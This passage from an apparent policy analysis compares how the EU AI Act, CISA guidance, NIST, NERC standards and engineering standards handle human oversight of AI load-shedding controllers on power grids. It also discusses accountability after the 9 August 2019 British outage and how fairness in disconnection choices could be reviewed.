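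The looser reading is more plausible, because the strict one would keep AI out of every task that is too fast for people, and the Act contains no such ban. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act permits fully automated operation. They note that oversight can include built-in constraints that the system can't override, which is how an approved list of feeders works. No court has had to choose between the readings, since the duty has not yet taken effect.

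The looser reading has a drawback, however. An operator who reconnects a district after ten minutes reverses the controller's output but can't undo what happened during the outage. Only oversight before the disconnection could have helped some customers.

Pressing the stop button on a load-shedding controller leads to a safe state only if something else will disconnect customers when the frequency falls. Compliance with Article 14 therefore depends partly on the fixed relays that back up the controller, although the Act doesn't treat them as AI.

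Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments weakened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Given the evidence that people often miss a machine's errors even when oversight is their job, a company would be unwise to treat that minimum as sufficient.

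### Advice from the cyber security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, led the work. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies come closer than the AI Act to asking for human approval. They advise companies to limit active control by AI unless there is a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and limits on response time. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing the control logic, they want companies to require a person to step in when triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

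The advice to "limit" AI still allows some uses, and the agencies' own examples include small trained models inside local controllers that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. But the advice fits load shedding badly. The agencies worry that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment, and putting a person in the loop would slow the response further. A company that followed the advice closely would leave the final seconds to fixed relays and use AI earlier, for instance to suggest relay settings for an engineer to approve the day before.

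The agencies' advice on stopping the AI is easier to apply to fast decisions. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance may become before they return the equipment to a system without AI, such as conventional automation or manual control. The agencies leave each company to set its own thresholds. They also want staff to practise working without the AI and to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading.

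Under the advice on suppliers, an operator should be able to switch off AI features built into a device, and the vendor should disclose any sign that the AI could act inappropriately. Without such terms in the contract, an operator might not know that a new controller contains a learned model.

The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, and they state that they don't discuss fairness, bias or wider ethical questions. This limit is reasonable for cyber security agencies, but a company could follow every recommendation without ever considering which customers its controller disconnects.

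### NIST's plan

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI and plans a version, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out what the profile should contain. The note dates from April 2026, before the profile existed, so it shows NIST's priorities but sets no requirements for companies.

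Sheh and Stanley emphasise deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same action. They also want AI systems to explain their decisions, degrade gradually and fail safely. These qualities suit fast decisions better than human approval does, because engineers can build and test them beforehand. One of the note's examples is a system that predicts and maintains stability with verifiable performance guarantees.

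Only one of the note's eight examples mentions a human in the loop, and it concerns software that monitors compliance and risk. Another is an optimiser that alerts human supervisors as conditions worsen. The examples suggest that NIST expects some infrastructure AI to act without human approval, although examples in a short planning document are weak evidence of a policy.

The existing framework includes fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Sheh and Stanley say the profile will address those characteristics. But they don't include fairness in their list of special requirements for infrastructure, so it's unclear how thoroughly the profile will cover it.

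### North American grid standards and a state law

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the larger grid companies in the United States and much of Canada, and American companies can face heavy fines for breaking them. Most of the standards specify what equipment has to achieve, whatever technology is inside it. Through 2025, no enforceable NERC standard set requirements specific to AI. NERC has discussed AI in real-time operations in non-binding guidance.

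The standard on automatic load shedding, PRC-006, was clearly written for decisions made in seconds. Planners must design a scheme and show in simulations that it would keep the frequency within set bounds if generation suddenly fell short of demand by up to 25 per cent. They must reassess the design at least every five years. Local companies must disconnect load as the scheme specifies. The standard does not require that an operator approve the disconnection or be able to interrupt it.

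A learned controller could operate under this standard, but with little freedom. It might choose which feeders to disconnect, as long as it shed the required amount of load at the required frequency. NERC's cyber security standards would also apply. They require extra protection for any common control system that can shed 300 megawatts or more without an operator, since an attacker who took it over could cause a large blackout.

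The standards affect who loses power, because operators' plans for shedding load by hand must minimise overlap with circuits that serve critical loads. This requirement protects hospitals and gas facilities better than households, but it doesn't address whether the remaining cuts fall evenly.

American states have begun to add their own laws. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the government's power to limit private computing, but it also requires companies that let certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to adopt a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. The company may write this policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements meets the requirement.

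Systems that make fast decisions can therefore easily comply with the Montana law, but mostly because it requires so little. It doesn't specify what a person must be able to do, and a company could meet it with a policy that gives operators no way to intervene. New York regulators have instead started by monitoring how utilities use AI, which may at least show them what needs a rule.

### What the engineering standards add

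IEC 61508, the international standard that defines the safety integrity levels, is not legally binding by itself. Companies follow it because regulators, insurers and customers often expect them to. The safety functions it covers can work without an operator, so it suits decisions made in seconds.

The standard requires engineers to analyse what a change to safety software could affect before they make it, and to repeat the relevant tests. Each retraining of a learned controller would count as such a change, so a company that retrains every week would need to repeat much of its safety work weekly. The 2010 edition also lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at level 2 and above. This covers only one technique and does not ban AI in general, but it shows how cautious the committee was.

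ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is a guide to using AI around safety functions. It distinguishes between AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, AI outside the function that could interfere with it, and AI that can't affect it. It also separates technology that existing safety standards can handle from technology that needs new methods or can't yet be made acceptable. TR 5469 describes the design that Sharma and Pursiainen suggest for the fastest tasks, with conventional safety functions around the AI. Engineers then base the proof of safety on those functions and have to show that the AI can't disable them.

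ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, deals with controllability. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify all this. Its main use here is to make a company treat a handover as something that takes time and can fail.

### The instruments compared

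The table compares what each instrument requires or recommends. "Company decides" means that the instrument requires a policy but leaves its content open.

| Instrument | Approval of each action | Monitoring | Limits set in advance | Stopping | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | By competent people | Built-in controls where feasible | Halt in a safe state | Automatic, kept at least six months |
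| CISA and partners, voluntary | Advised for active control | For drift and anomalies | Safe operating bounds | Return to a system without AI | Inputs, outputs and the AI's own identity |
| NIST profile, as planned | Not settled | For conditions outside the tested range | Verified guardrails | Fail-safe operation | Traceable reasons for recommendations |
| NERC standards, mandatory | No | Regular studies of the scheme | Amount to shed and frequency | Not for automatic shedding | Security events |
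| Montana law, mandatory | No | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |
| IEC 61508, by contract or custom | No | Tests and self-checks | Required reliability | A defined safe state | Failures and changes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, advisory | No | Of the AI's behaviour | Conventional safety functions around the AI | Conventional function takes over | Not a main topic |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, voluntary | No | Observable state | Conditions for a handover | Transfer of control | Not a main topic |

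Only the cyber security agencies recommend approval as the normal arrangement for active control. The others rely on some mixture of monitoring, limits and a way to stop the system. None of them gives a time within which a person must be able to act, so each company has to work out its own time budget and decide what counts as effective oversight within it.

### One learned controller under all of them

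The figures in this example are invented. A large European grid company that its government has identified as critical has a controller that acts when the frequency falls to 49.2 hertz. The controller selects feeders from an approved list of 400 and disconnects up to 300 megawatts in total. Fixed relays on other feeders start disconnecting customers at 49.0 hertz. If the frequency falls by 0.4 hertz per second, the relays act half a second after the controller should have.

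The controller is probably high-risk under the AI Act, because its purpose is to prevent a collapse and a malfunction could cut off people who depend on medical equipment. But the company could argue that it isn't. The Commission says in its draft guidelines that classification should take account of any backup that could prevent the harm, and the relays would act if the controller did nothing. That argument is sound when the controller fails to act, but not when it disconnects the wrong district, because the relays can't reconnect anybody. If regulators accepted it anyway, a sensible backup would free the company from having to oversee the controller.

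A person cannot approve a decision in half a second, so the design conflicts with the agencies' advice on active control. The company could avoid this conflict if the controller proposed an order of disconnection each afternoon, an engineer approved it, and the relays followed it. Checking all 400 feeders at 30 seconds each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The engineer would probably check only the changes since the day before, and might miss a slow drift towards one district because each day's change would be small.

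This redesign could also affect the controller's legal status. The Commission's examples place several tools that only advise grid operators outside the high-risk class. If the company persuaded a regulator that its software now only made recommendations, the Article 14 duties would no longer apply, although the software would still largely determine who lost power. The regulator could reasonably reply that the 2026 definition includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, and that a bad recommendation could do that if an engineer approved it in a hurry.

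The company needs monitoring staff who know the conditions in which engineers tested the controller and can switch it off when the forecast goes beyond those conditions. That would satisfy the looser reading of Article 14 and most of the agencies' advice on drift. The operators' screen should also show whether the relays are working, because the controller's safe state depends on them.

The approved list and the 300-megawatt maximum are limits set in advance, and they would meet much of what the engineering standards require. Keeping the relays on separate feeders also matters. If the relays were meant to remove 1,000 megawatts but the controller had just disconnected 300 megawatts of the same customers, the relays would remove only 700 more, which might not be enough. TR 5469 directs engineers to look for this kind of interference from AI outside the safety function.

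Stopping works well at both speeds. If the controller freezes, the relays take over without needing a message because they measure the frequency themselves. An operator who distrusts the controller can switch it off minutes or hours ahead. But the operator can't take over during the event, and the company should say so in its documents instead of listing "manual override" as a safeguard.

In the United States, the same controller would have to fit NERC's load-shedding scheme, with settings suited to a 60-hertz grid. Its maximum of 300 megawatts would put it exactly at the threshold for extra cybersecurity rules. A company might be tempted to lower the maximum to 299 megawatts to avoid those rules, though the risk would be almost the same.

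The log should record the frequency, the feeders available, the feeders chosen and the model version. The agencies suggest giving the AI a separate identity, which is useful because a record might otherwise not show whether the controller, a relay or an operator opened a breaker. A technical log can still leave out what happened to people. To find out how often each district has lost power, the company has to match feeder numbers to places and add up the cuts over several years.

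### Few of the instruments ask who bears the harm

Suppose the controller learns that disconnecting one poor district reliably relieves the grid, because its homes have few solar panels and no useful generation is lost. It then disconnects that district in eight events out of ten. The controller would still pass nearly every test in the table, because it stays within its list and its maximum, operators can stop it, and the log is complete.

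The AI Act's data rules might expose the pattern. Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases in training data that are likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. But someone would have to think of comparing districts, and poverty is a less certain ground for a discrimination claim than ethnic origin.

Two other articles of the Act would have applied more directly, but both make an exception for the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, including which groups it is likely to affect. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The 2026 amendments simplified the paperwork for the rights assessment but left the exception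 in place.

The Commission's draft leaves another gap because software designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, would not count as a safety component. If the grid company added a monitor that blocked repeated cuts to the same district purely for fairness, the Act's high-risk rules would probably not cover the monitor. One of the Commission's traffic examples also emphasizes physical harm. It describes a system that can give some road users priority over others, and lists better traffic flow as a key advantage. The example treats the system as high-risk because of accidents and blocked ambulances, but does not address which road users have to wait.

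Defenders of this division could argue that safety law should deal with safety, and that energy law and elected governments should decide who goes without power. This argument has some merit, because neither engineers who certify software nor a cyber security agency has special authority to rank a hospital above a school. The EU's 2019 regulation on preparing for electricity crises requires governments to specify which users deserve special protection from disconnection, but it places that duty in the framework for manual load shedding, where operators have time to choose circuits, and not in the rules for automatic cuts. In Britain, Ofgem's expectation about critical sites has no equivalent for patients at home.

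The division therefore provides the least protection against unfairness in the fastest cuts, even though people choose the feeders long in advance and have plenty of time to consider fairness. A regulator could fix much of this problem with a licence condition that limits how often the controller may disconnect the same district and requires a published reason for any exception. The engineer who approves the list of 400 feeders would be the obvious person to check compliance, provided the list shows how many people on each feeder depend on electricity to stay alive.

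## Investigating failures, assigning responsibility and revising the limits

If a district loses power every time the relays operate, its residents may want to know who decided that, and they can't find out from a log of feeder numbers. No witness can explain an automatic decision made in a few seconds, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from records. This is possible only if someone arranged beforehand to keep them.

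### Judging a decision nobody watched

On a grid, a cause and its effect may be a fraction of a second apart. Suppose two power stations fail 0.3 seconds apart, and the clock at the second is half a second slow. The second station will appear in the records to have failed first, and the investigator may blame the wrong one. Recorders that take their time from satellites avoid this problem.

Devices must also record data often enough to show what happened. After the disconnections of 9 August 2019, Ofgem could not establish how much local generation had stopped in each place, or why, because most network companies recorded it only every half-hour. Even the amount of demand the relays disconnected is uncertain. Ofgem estimates 892 megawatts, while *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary by the energy consultancy TNEI, gives 931.

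The investigator then needs the settings in force at that moment and the name of whoever approved them. The settings on file may not match those in the equipment. Rule changes in 2010 and 2014 should have made local generators above 5 megawatts less likely to disconnect in a disturbance, but Ofgem suspected that some owners had never changed their settings. It also heard that manufacturers had built limits into some equipment without the owners or the network companies knowing. For a learned controller, the company has to keep the exact version of the model and all its inputs, because the next retraining will replace that version. Logs kept for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, would not show that one district had suffered most of the cuts over several years.

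Engineers can use these records to replay the event in a simulator. NESO did this for a disturbance on 14 March 2025, and the simulated frequency closely followed the recorded one. It acknowledges that an exact match would require complete information about the grid and the timing and size of each failure, which is impractical to collect. Some of the data are also wrong. Bell notes that 2.8 per cent of the power-flow meters on the transmission network send readings with the sign reversed. The investigator should therefore replay the event unchanged, to check that the simulator can reproduce what happened, before using it to test alternatives.

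The last step is to compare the decision with the other decisions the rules allowed. In this invented case, a learned controller had to shed 20 megawatts using feeders from an approved list.

| Option | Demand removed | Homes cut off | Registered medical patients cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller did | 20 MW | 9,000 | 14 |
| Permitted alternative A | 16 MW | 7,000 | 2 |
| Permitted alternative B | 21 MW | 9,500 | 3 |

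Alternative A would not have removed enough demand. Alternative B would have, and would have spared 11 patients, but would have cut off another 500 homes. If the controller had the patient numbers and gave them little weight, the people who set and tested the weights have to explain why. If the company held the numbers but never supplied them to the controller, whoever specified its inputs has to explain that. If nobody had collected them, the company's managers and perhaps the regulator have to explain the gap. The investigator should use only information that was available at the time, since almost any decision looks careless with hindsight.

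### Can a machine do harm that nobody answers for?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it would be unjust to blame either the maker or the operator for harm done by a machine that goes on learning after delivery. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it, which requires knowing roughly what the machine will do and being able to prevent it. The maker of a fixed relay has that knowledge. A learning machine's behaviour depends on experience its maker never saw, and its operator can't predict it either. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas could not close.

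The main reply is that people can be responsible without having predicted the particular decision. The owner of an untrained dog can't predict whom it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite somebody if it runs loose in a park. Similarly, the designers of a load-shedding controller might not know that it would repeatedly cut power to one poor district. But they could foresee that a controller rewarded only for reducing load at low cost might keep cutting off the same place, and they could test for that. On this view, designers, owners and regulators remain answerable for the kinds of behaviour they could have foreseen, and for putting a machine into service when they knew they couldn't predict what it would do.

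The reply is convincing for patterns that a test could have revealed, but weaker for a failure that no reasonable test would have found. The law can still make the owner pay through strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. That compensates the victim without identifying anyone who did wrong, so some of Matthias's gap remains, though it is much narrower than he suggested.

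### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

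One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which operators cut back the emergency cooling water. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They made a serious mistake, but the presidential commission that investigated also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators had made the same mistake without serious harm. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

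*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as a scapegoat. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before it. It first warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled privately with relatives of the victim. The driver was partly to blame, since she might have braked in time if she had been watching the road instead of a television programme. The stronger objection is that the law punished only her, although investigators had also faulted the company.

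Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three forms of human involvement. The examples and the last column below apply their distinction to a grid.

| Form | What the person can do | Example | What the person can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine continue or stop it | An operator with a stop button | Failing to stop it when there was a clear sign and enough time |
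| Endpoint action | Make the final choice once the machine has finished | An operator picks one of three switching plans | The choice, if the plans and the information were adequate |
| Involved interaction | Exchange information with the machine repeatedly | An operator and a program revise a plan together | A share of the result that may be hard to separate from the program's |

One argument, based on an abstract model of computation, is that repeated exchanges between a person and a machine create an unavoidable trade-off. The exchanges give the person more influence and make the machine's steps easier to follow, but they also make it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. The trade-off may be milder in practice, because a log of each exchange would show who proposed what.

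Their model also suggests a test. Asking a person a question gives them real influence only if different answers could lead to different results. An investigator can replay the decision with a different answer, and if the controller does the same thing, the operator was not directing it. A person who can only stop the machine fails this test, though stopping it may still be an important safeguard. During automatic load shedding, nobody in the control room has even that much influence. The engineer who approved the list of feeders months earlier had a good deal of influence, but an inquiry that interviews only the staff on shift will miss that engineer.

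### Who paid after 9 August 2019

The British investigation ended with payments of £10.5 million. The table draws on Ofgem's report and its case page, *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*.

| Company | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsea One, an offshore wind farm | Its output fell by 737 megawatts just after the lightning strike | Paid £4.5 million |
| RWE, owner of the Little Barford gas power station | The station lost 641 megawatts in three steps | Paid £4.5 million |
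| UK Power Networks | Two of its local companies reconnected customers without instruction | Paid £1.5 million |
| SP Distribution | A relay with the wrong setting cut off 22 megawatts in Scotland | No payment |
| National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor | Its reserve did not cover the combined loss | Ofgem closed the case |

The payments were voluntary and went into a redress fund for charities that help energy customers, so they didn't directly compensate the people who had lost power. Ofgem noted that some companies disagreed about the extent of any breach, and it made no formal legal finding.

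The Little Barford payment is relevant to the responsibility gap because nobody found out why three speed sensors at the power station disagreed, which caused its steam turbine to shut down. RWE still acknowledged its part, because the Grid Code requires a power station to stay connected after a fault of this kind, whatever is happening inside it. A regulator could write a similar rule for learned controllers. The owner would answer for a specified result, such as never cutting off an unprotected clinic, even if no engineer could explain the controller's decision.

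Earlier modelling had suggested that the voltage control system at the Hornsea wind farm would perform poorly at the full planned output of 1,200 megawatts. The operator had a software fix ready, due to be installed a few days after the failure, but had not discussed the problem with National Grid ESO. The modelling had not predicted trouble at 799 megawatts, the output that day. The owners could therefore have foreseen this kind of failure, though probably not when it would happen.

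The other two cases show that penalties depended more on the rules than on the harm. UK Power Networks paid because it had configured its systems in a way that reconnected customers too early, which could have endangered the recovery but had no effect on the day. SP Distribution's wrong setting cut people off, but Ofgem found no apparent breach, because Scottish companies did not have to disconnect anyone at that frequency and SP Distribution was therefore not carrying out load shedding under the code.

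Nobody was penalised for the choice of which customers to disconnect. Ofgem closed its cases against the other network companies because they appeared to have met their obligations, which did not include sparing any particular customers. Fining a company for following the rules would be unfair, so the question of responsibility passes to the people who made them. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) explains that Ofgem has a key role in approving changes to the industry's codes. Ofgem was therefore judging rules for which it shared responsibility, and an outside reviewer such as Bell is better placed to criticise them.

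Ofgem kept the case against National Grid ESO open for longer, then closed it on "administrative priority grounds" because the security standards were about to change. In a statement now on NESO's website, the operator said it was pleased that the official reports confirmed "no link between our actions and the power cuts". The operator had held the reserve it believed the standard required. But the amount of reserve helps determine how often customers lose power, so somebody has to be accountable for that amount even when the operator has complied.

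Newcastle airport lost power because it was not a Protected Site under the emergency code for electricity supply. According to TNEI, it later applied for that status and obtained it, so load shedding should no longer disconnect it. The percentages of demand that must be disconnected have not changed, so its network company has to disconnect the same amount elsewhere. An airport has staff who can make such an application, but a patient on a home ventilator would probably not know that the list of Protected Sites exists.

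Ofgem recommended considering a new licence duty that would require network companies to treat customers fairly during load shedding, avoid disrupting essential services where possible and restore power within a reasonable time. Such a duty would give Ofgem grounds it largely lacked in 2019 to question a company's choice of which districts to disconnect.

### The review promised in 2020

In January 2020 the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee promised a "fundamental review" of load shedding, with a progress report due by March. The industry had last changed the settings in April 2007, when it raised the final stage from 47.0 to 47.8 hertz because the lower stages might have acted too slowly to save the grid.

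A group set up by the committee then reported on the scheme's performance in 2020, and National Grid ESO and a network company published the final report of their project on a new design in 2022. NESO still describes a 2001 review as the last full one. In January 2026 Bell asked NESO to publish the most recent review's findings and recommended changes, and to say whether anyone had made those changes.

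In March 2026, more than six years after the promise of a comprehensive review, NESO announced that it would begin that year and probably continue into 2027, with regular reviews afterwards. Bell had wanted it sooner. The review will cover the trigger frequencies, the stages, regional effects, small generators and the data available to investigators. NESO's outline does not mention hospitals or other essential services, although Ofgem asked in 2020 for guidance on how to treat them, and it isn't clear who will review the choice of customers to disconnect.

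NESO lists a proposed Grid Code change that would introduce a protocol for rotating disconnections, with a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026. Rotation can spread a long shortage across districts, but it doesn't determine which districts the relays disconnect in the first few seconds.

Publishing a response to each recommendation makes such delays easier to see. After a fire at the North Hyde substation closed Heathrow airport in March 2025, NESO made 12 recommendations. *NESO's North Hyde report*, from the British energy department (DESNZ), sets out how the government will address them. A similar list for load shedding, with a name and a date beside each item, would have let anyone check in 2021 or 2023 whether the promised review was on schedule.

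### How to revise a limit before it fails

A company that revises its limits only after a blackout will learn very slowly, because load shedding is rare in Britain. Near misses are more common. EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reports that the frequency stayed below 49.8 hertz, NESO's normal lower bound, for extended periods on the evening of 23 June 2026, during a heatwave. It remained within statutory limits, and customers kept their supply. But NESO's risk calculation assumes that the frequency is only 0.15 hertz from normal when a failure begins, so a failure that evening could have started from a worse position than that. At the earlier example's rate of 0.37 hertz per second, starting from 49.8 hertz instead of 50 would bring load shedding about half a second sooner. A frequency outside the range that engineers assumed should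 lead to a review even if nobody loses power.

Near-miss reports also depend on staff being willing to write them. After an MP said that whistleblowers had raised concerns about NESO's record keeping, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses. It found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, but it did find a "significant disconnect" between the control room and the leadership (Young, 2026, *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership*). NESO accepted the recommendations, and its chief executive resigned on 3 December 2026. Ofgem is still examining whether concern about reputation affected decisions that week and aims to publish its conclusions on grid security by the end of January 2027.

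American aviation makes reporting easier by having pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A grid could have a similar arrangement, but the reports would also need enough detail for outsiders to learn from them. Bell sampled the disturbance reports that the Grid Code now requires and judged that they contained too little information to serve their original purpose.

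Gradual changes in who is connected need their own trigger for review. Suppose a substation served 10 megawatts of demand and had 2 megawatts of local solar output when engineers put it in stage one. Disconnecting it would have relieved the grid by 8 megawatts. If solar output grows to 7 megawatts, the relief falls to 3, even though the relay is unchanged. The company could review any substation where the expected relief has fallen by a quarter, a clinic has opened, or the number of registered patients has risen sharply.

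An expiry date on a relay's setting catches changes that no other trigger detects. However, the relay has to keep working after the setting expires, because switching it off would leave the grid unprotected. The expiry should therefore require people to act. If nobody has renewed the setting in time, the company might have to publish the reason and give the regulator a new deadline.

Frequent revision is risky because engineers can make mistakes when they change equipment. If they enter the wrong value once in 500 changes, a company that resets 500 relays will, on average, set one incorrectly. A review should often end by confirming the existing setting, and staff should test every relay they change.

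Each setting also needs a record of the reasons for it, with the facts kept separate from the value judgement. Here is an invented record for one feeder.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Feeder 112 belongs to stage one |
| Facts | 3,100 homes; nine registered medical patients; no generation |
| Alternative rejected | Feeder 113, with 2,000 homes and a clinic that has no generator |
| Value judgement | Keeping the clinic open justifies cutting off 1,100 more homes |
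| Who decided | The network planning manager, after consulting both districts |
| What would reopen it | The clinic installs a generator, or feeder 112 has more than 15 registered patients |
| Expiry | Three years after approval |

If the clinic later installs a generator and tests it regularly, an engineer can see that the main reason for sparing feeder 113 no longer applies. If the facts are unchanged but residents of feeder 112 think the value judgement was wrong, the engineer has no special authority to decide, and the company should refer the question to the people who approved the judgement or to their successors. The residents should be able to request that review themselves, as Newcastle airport did, without first having to lose power.
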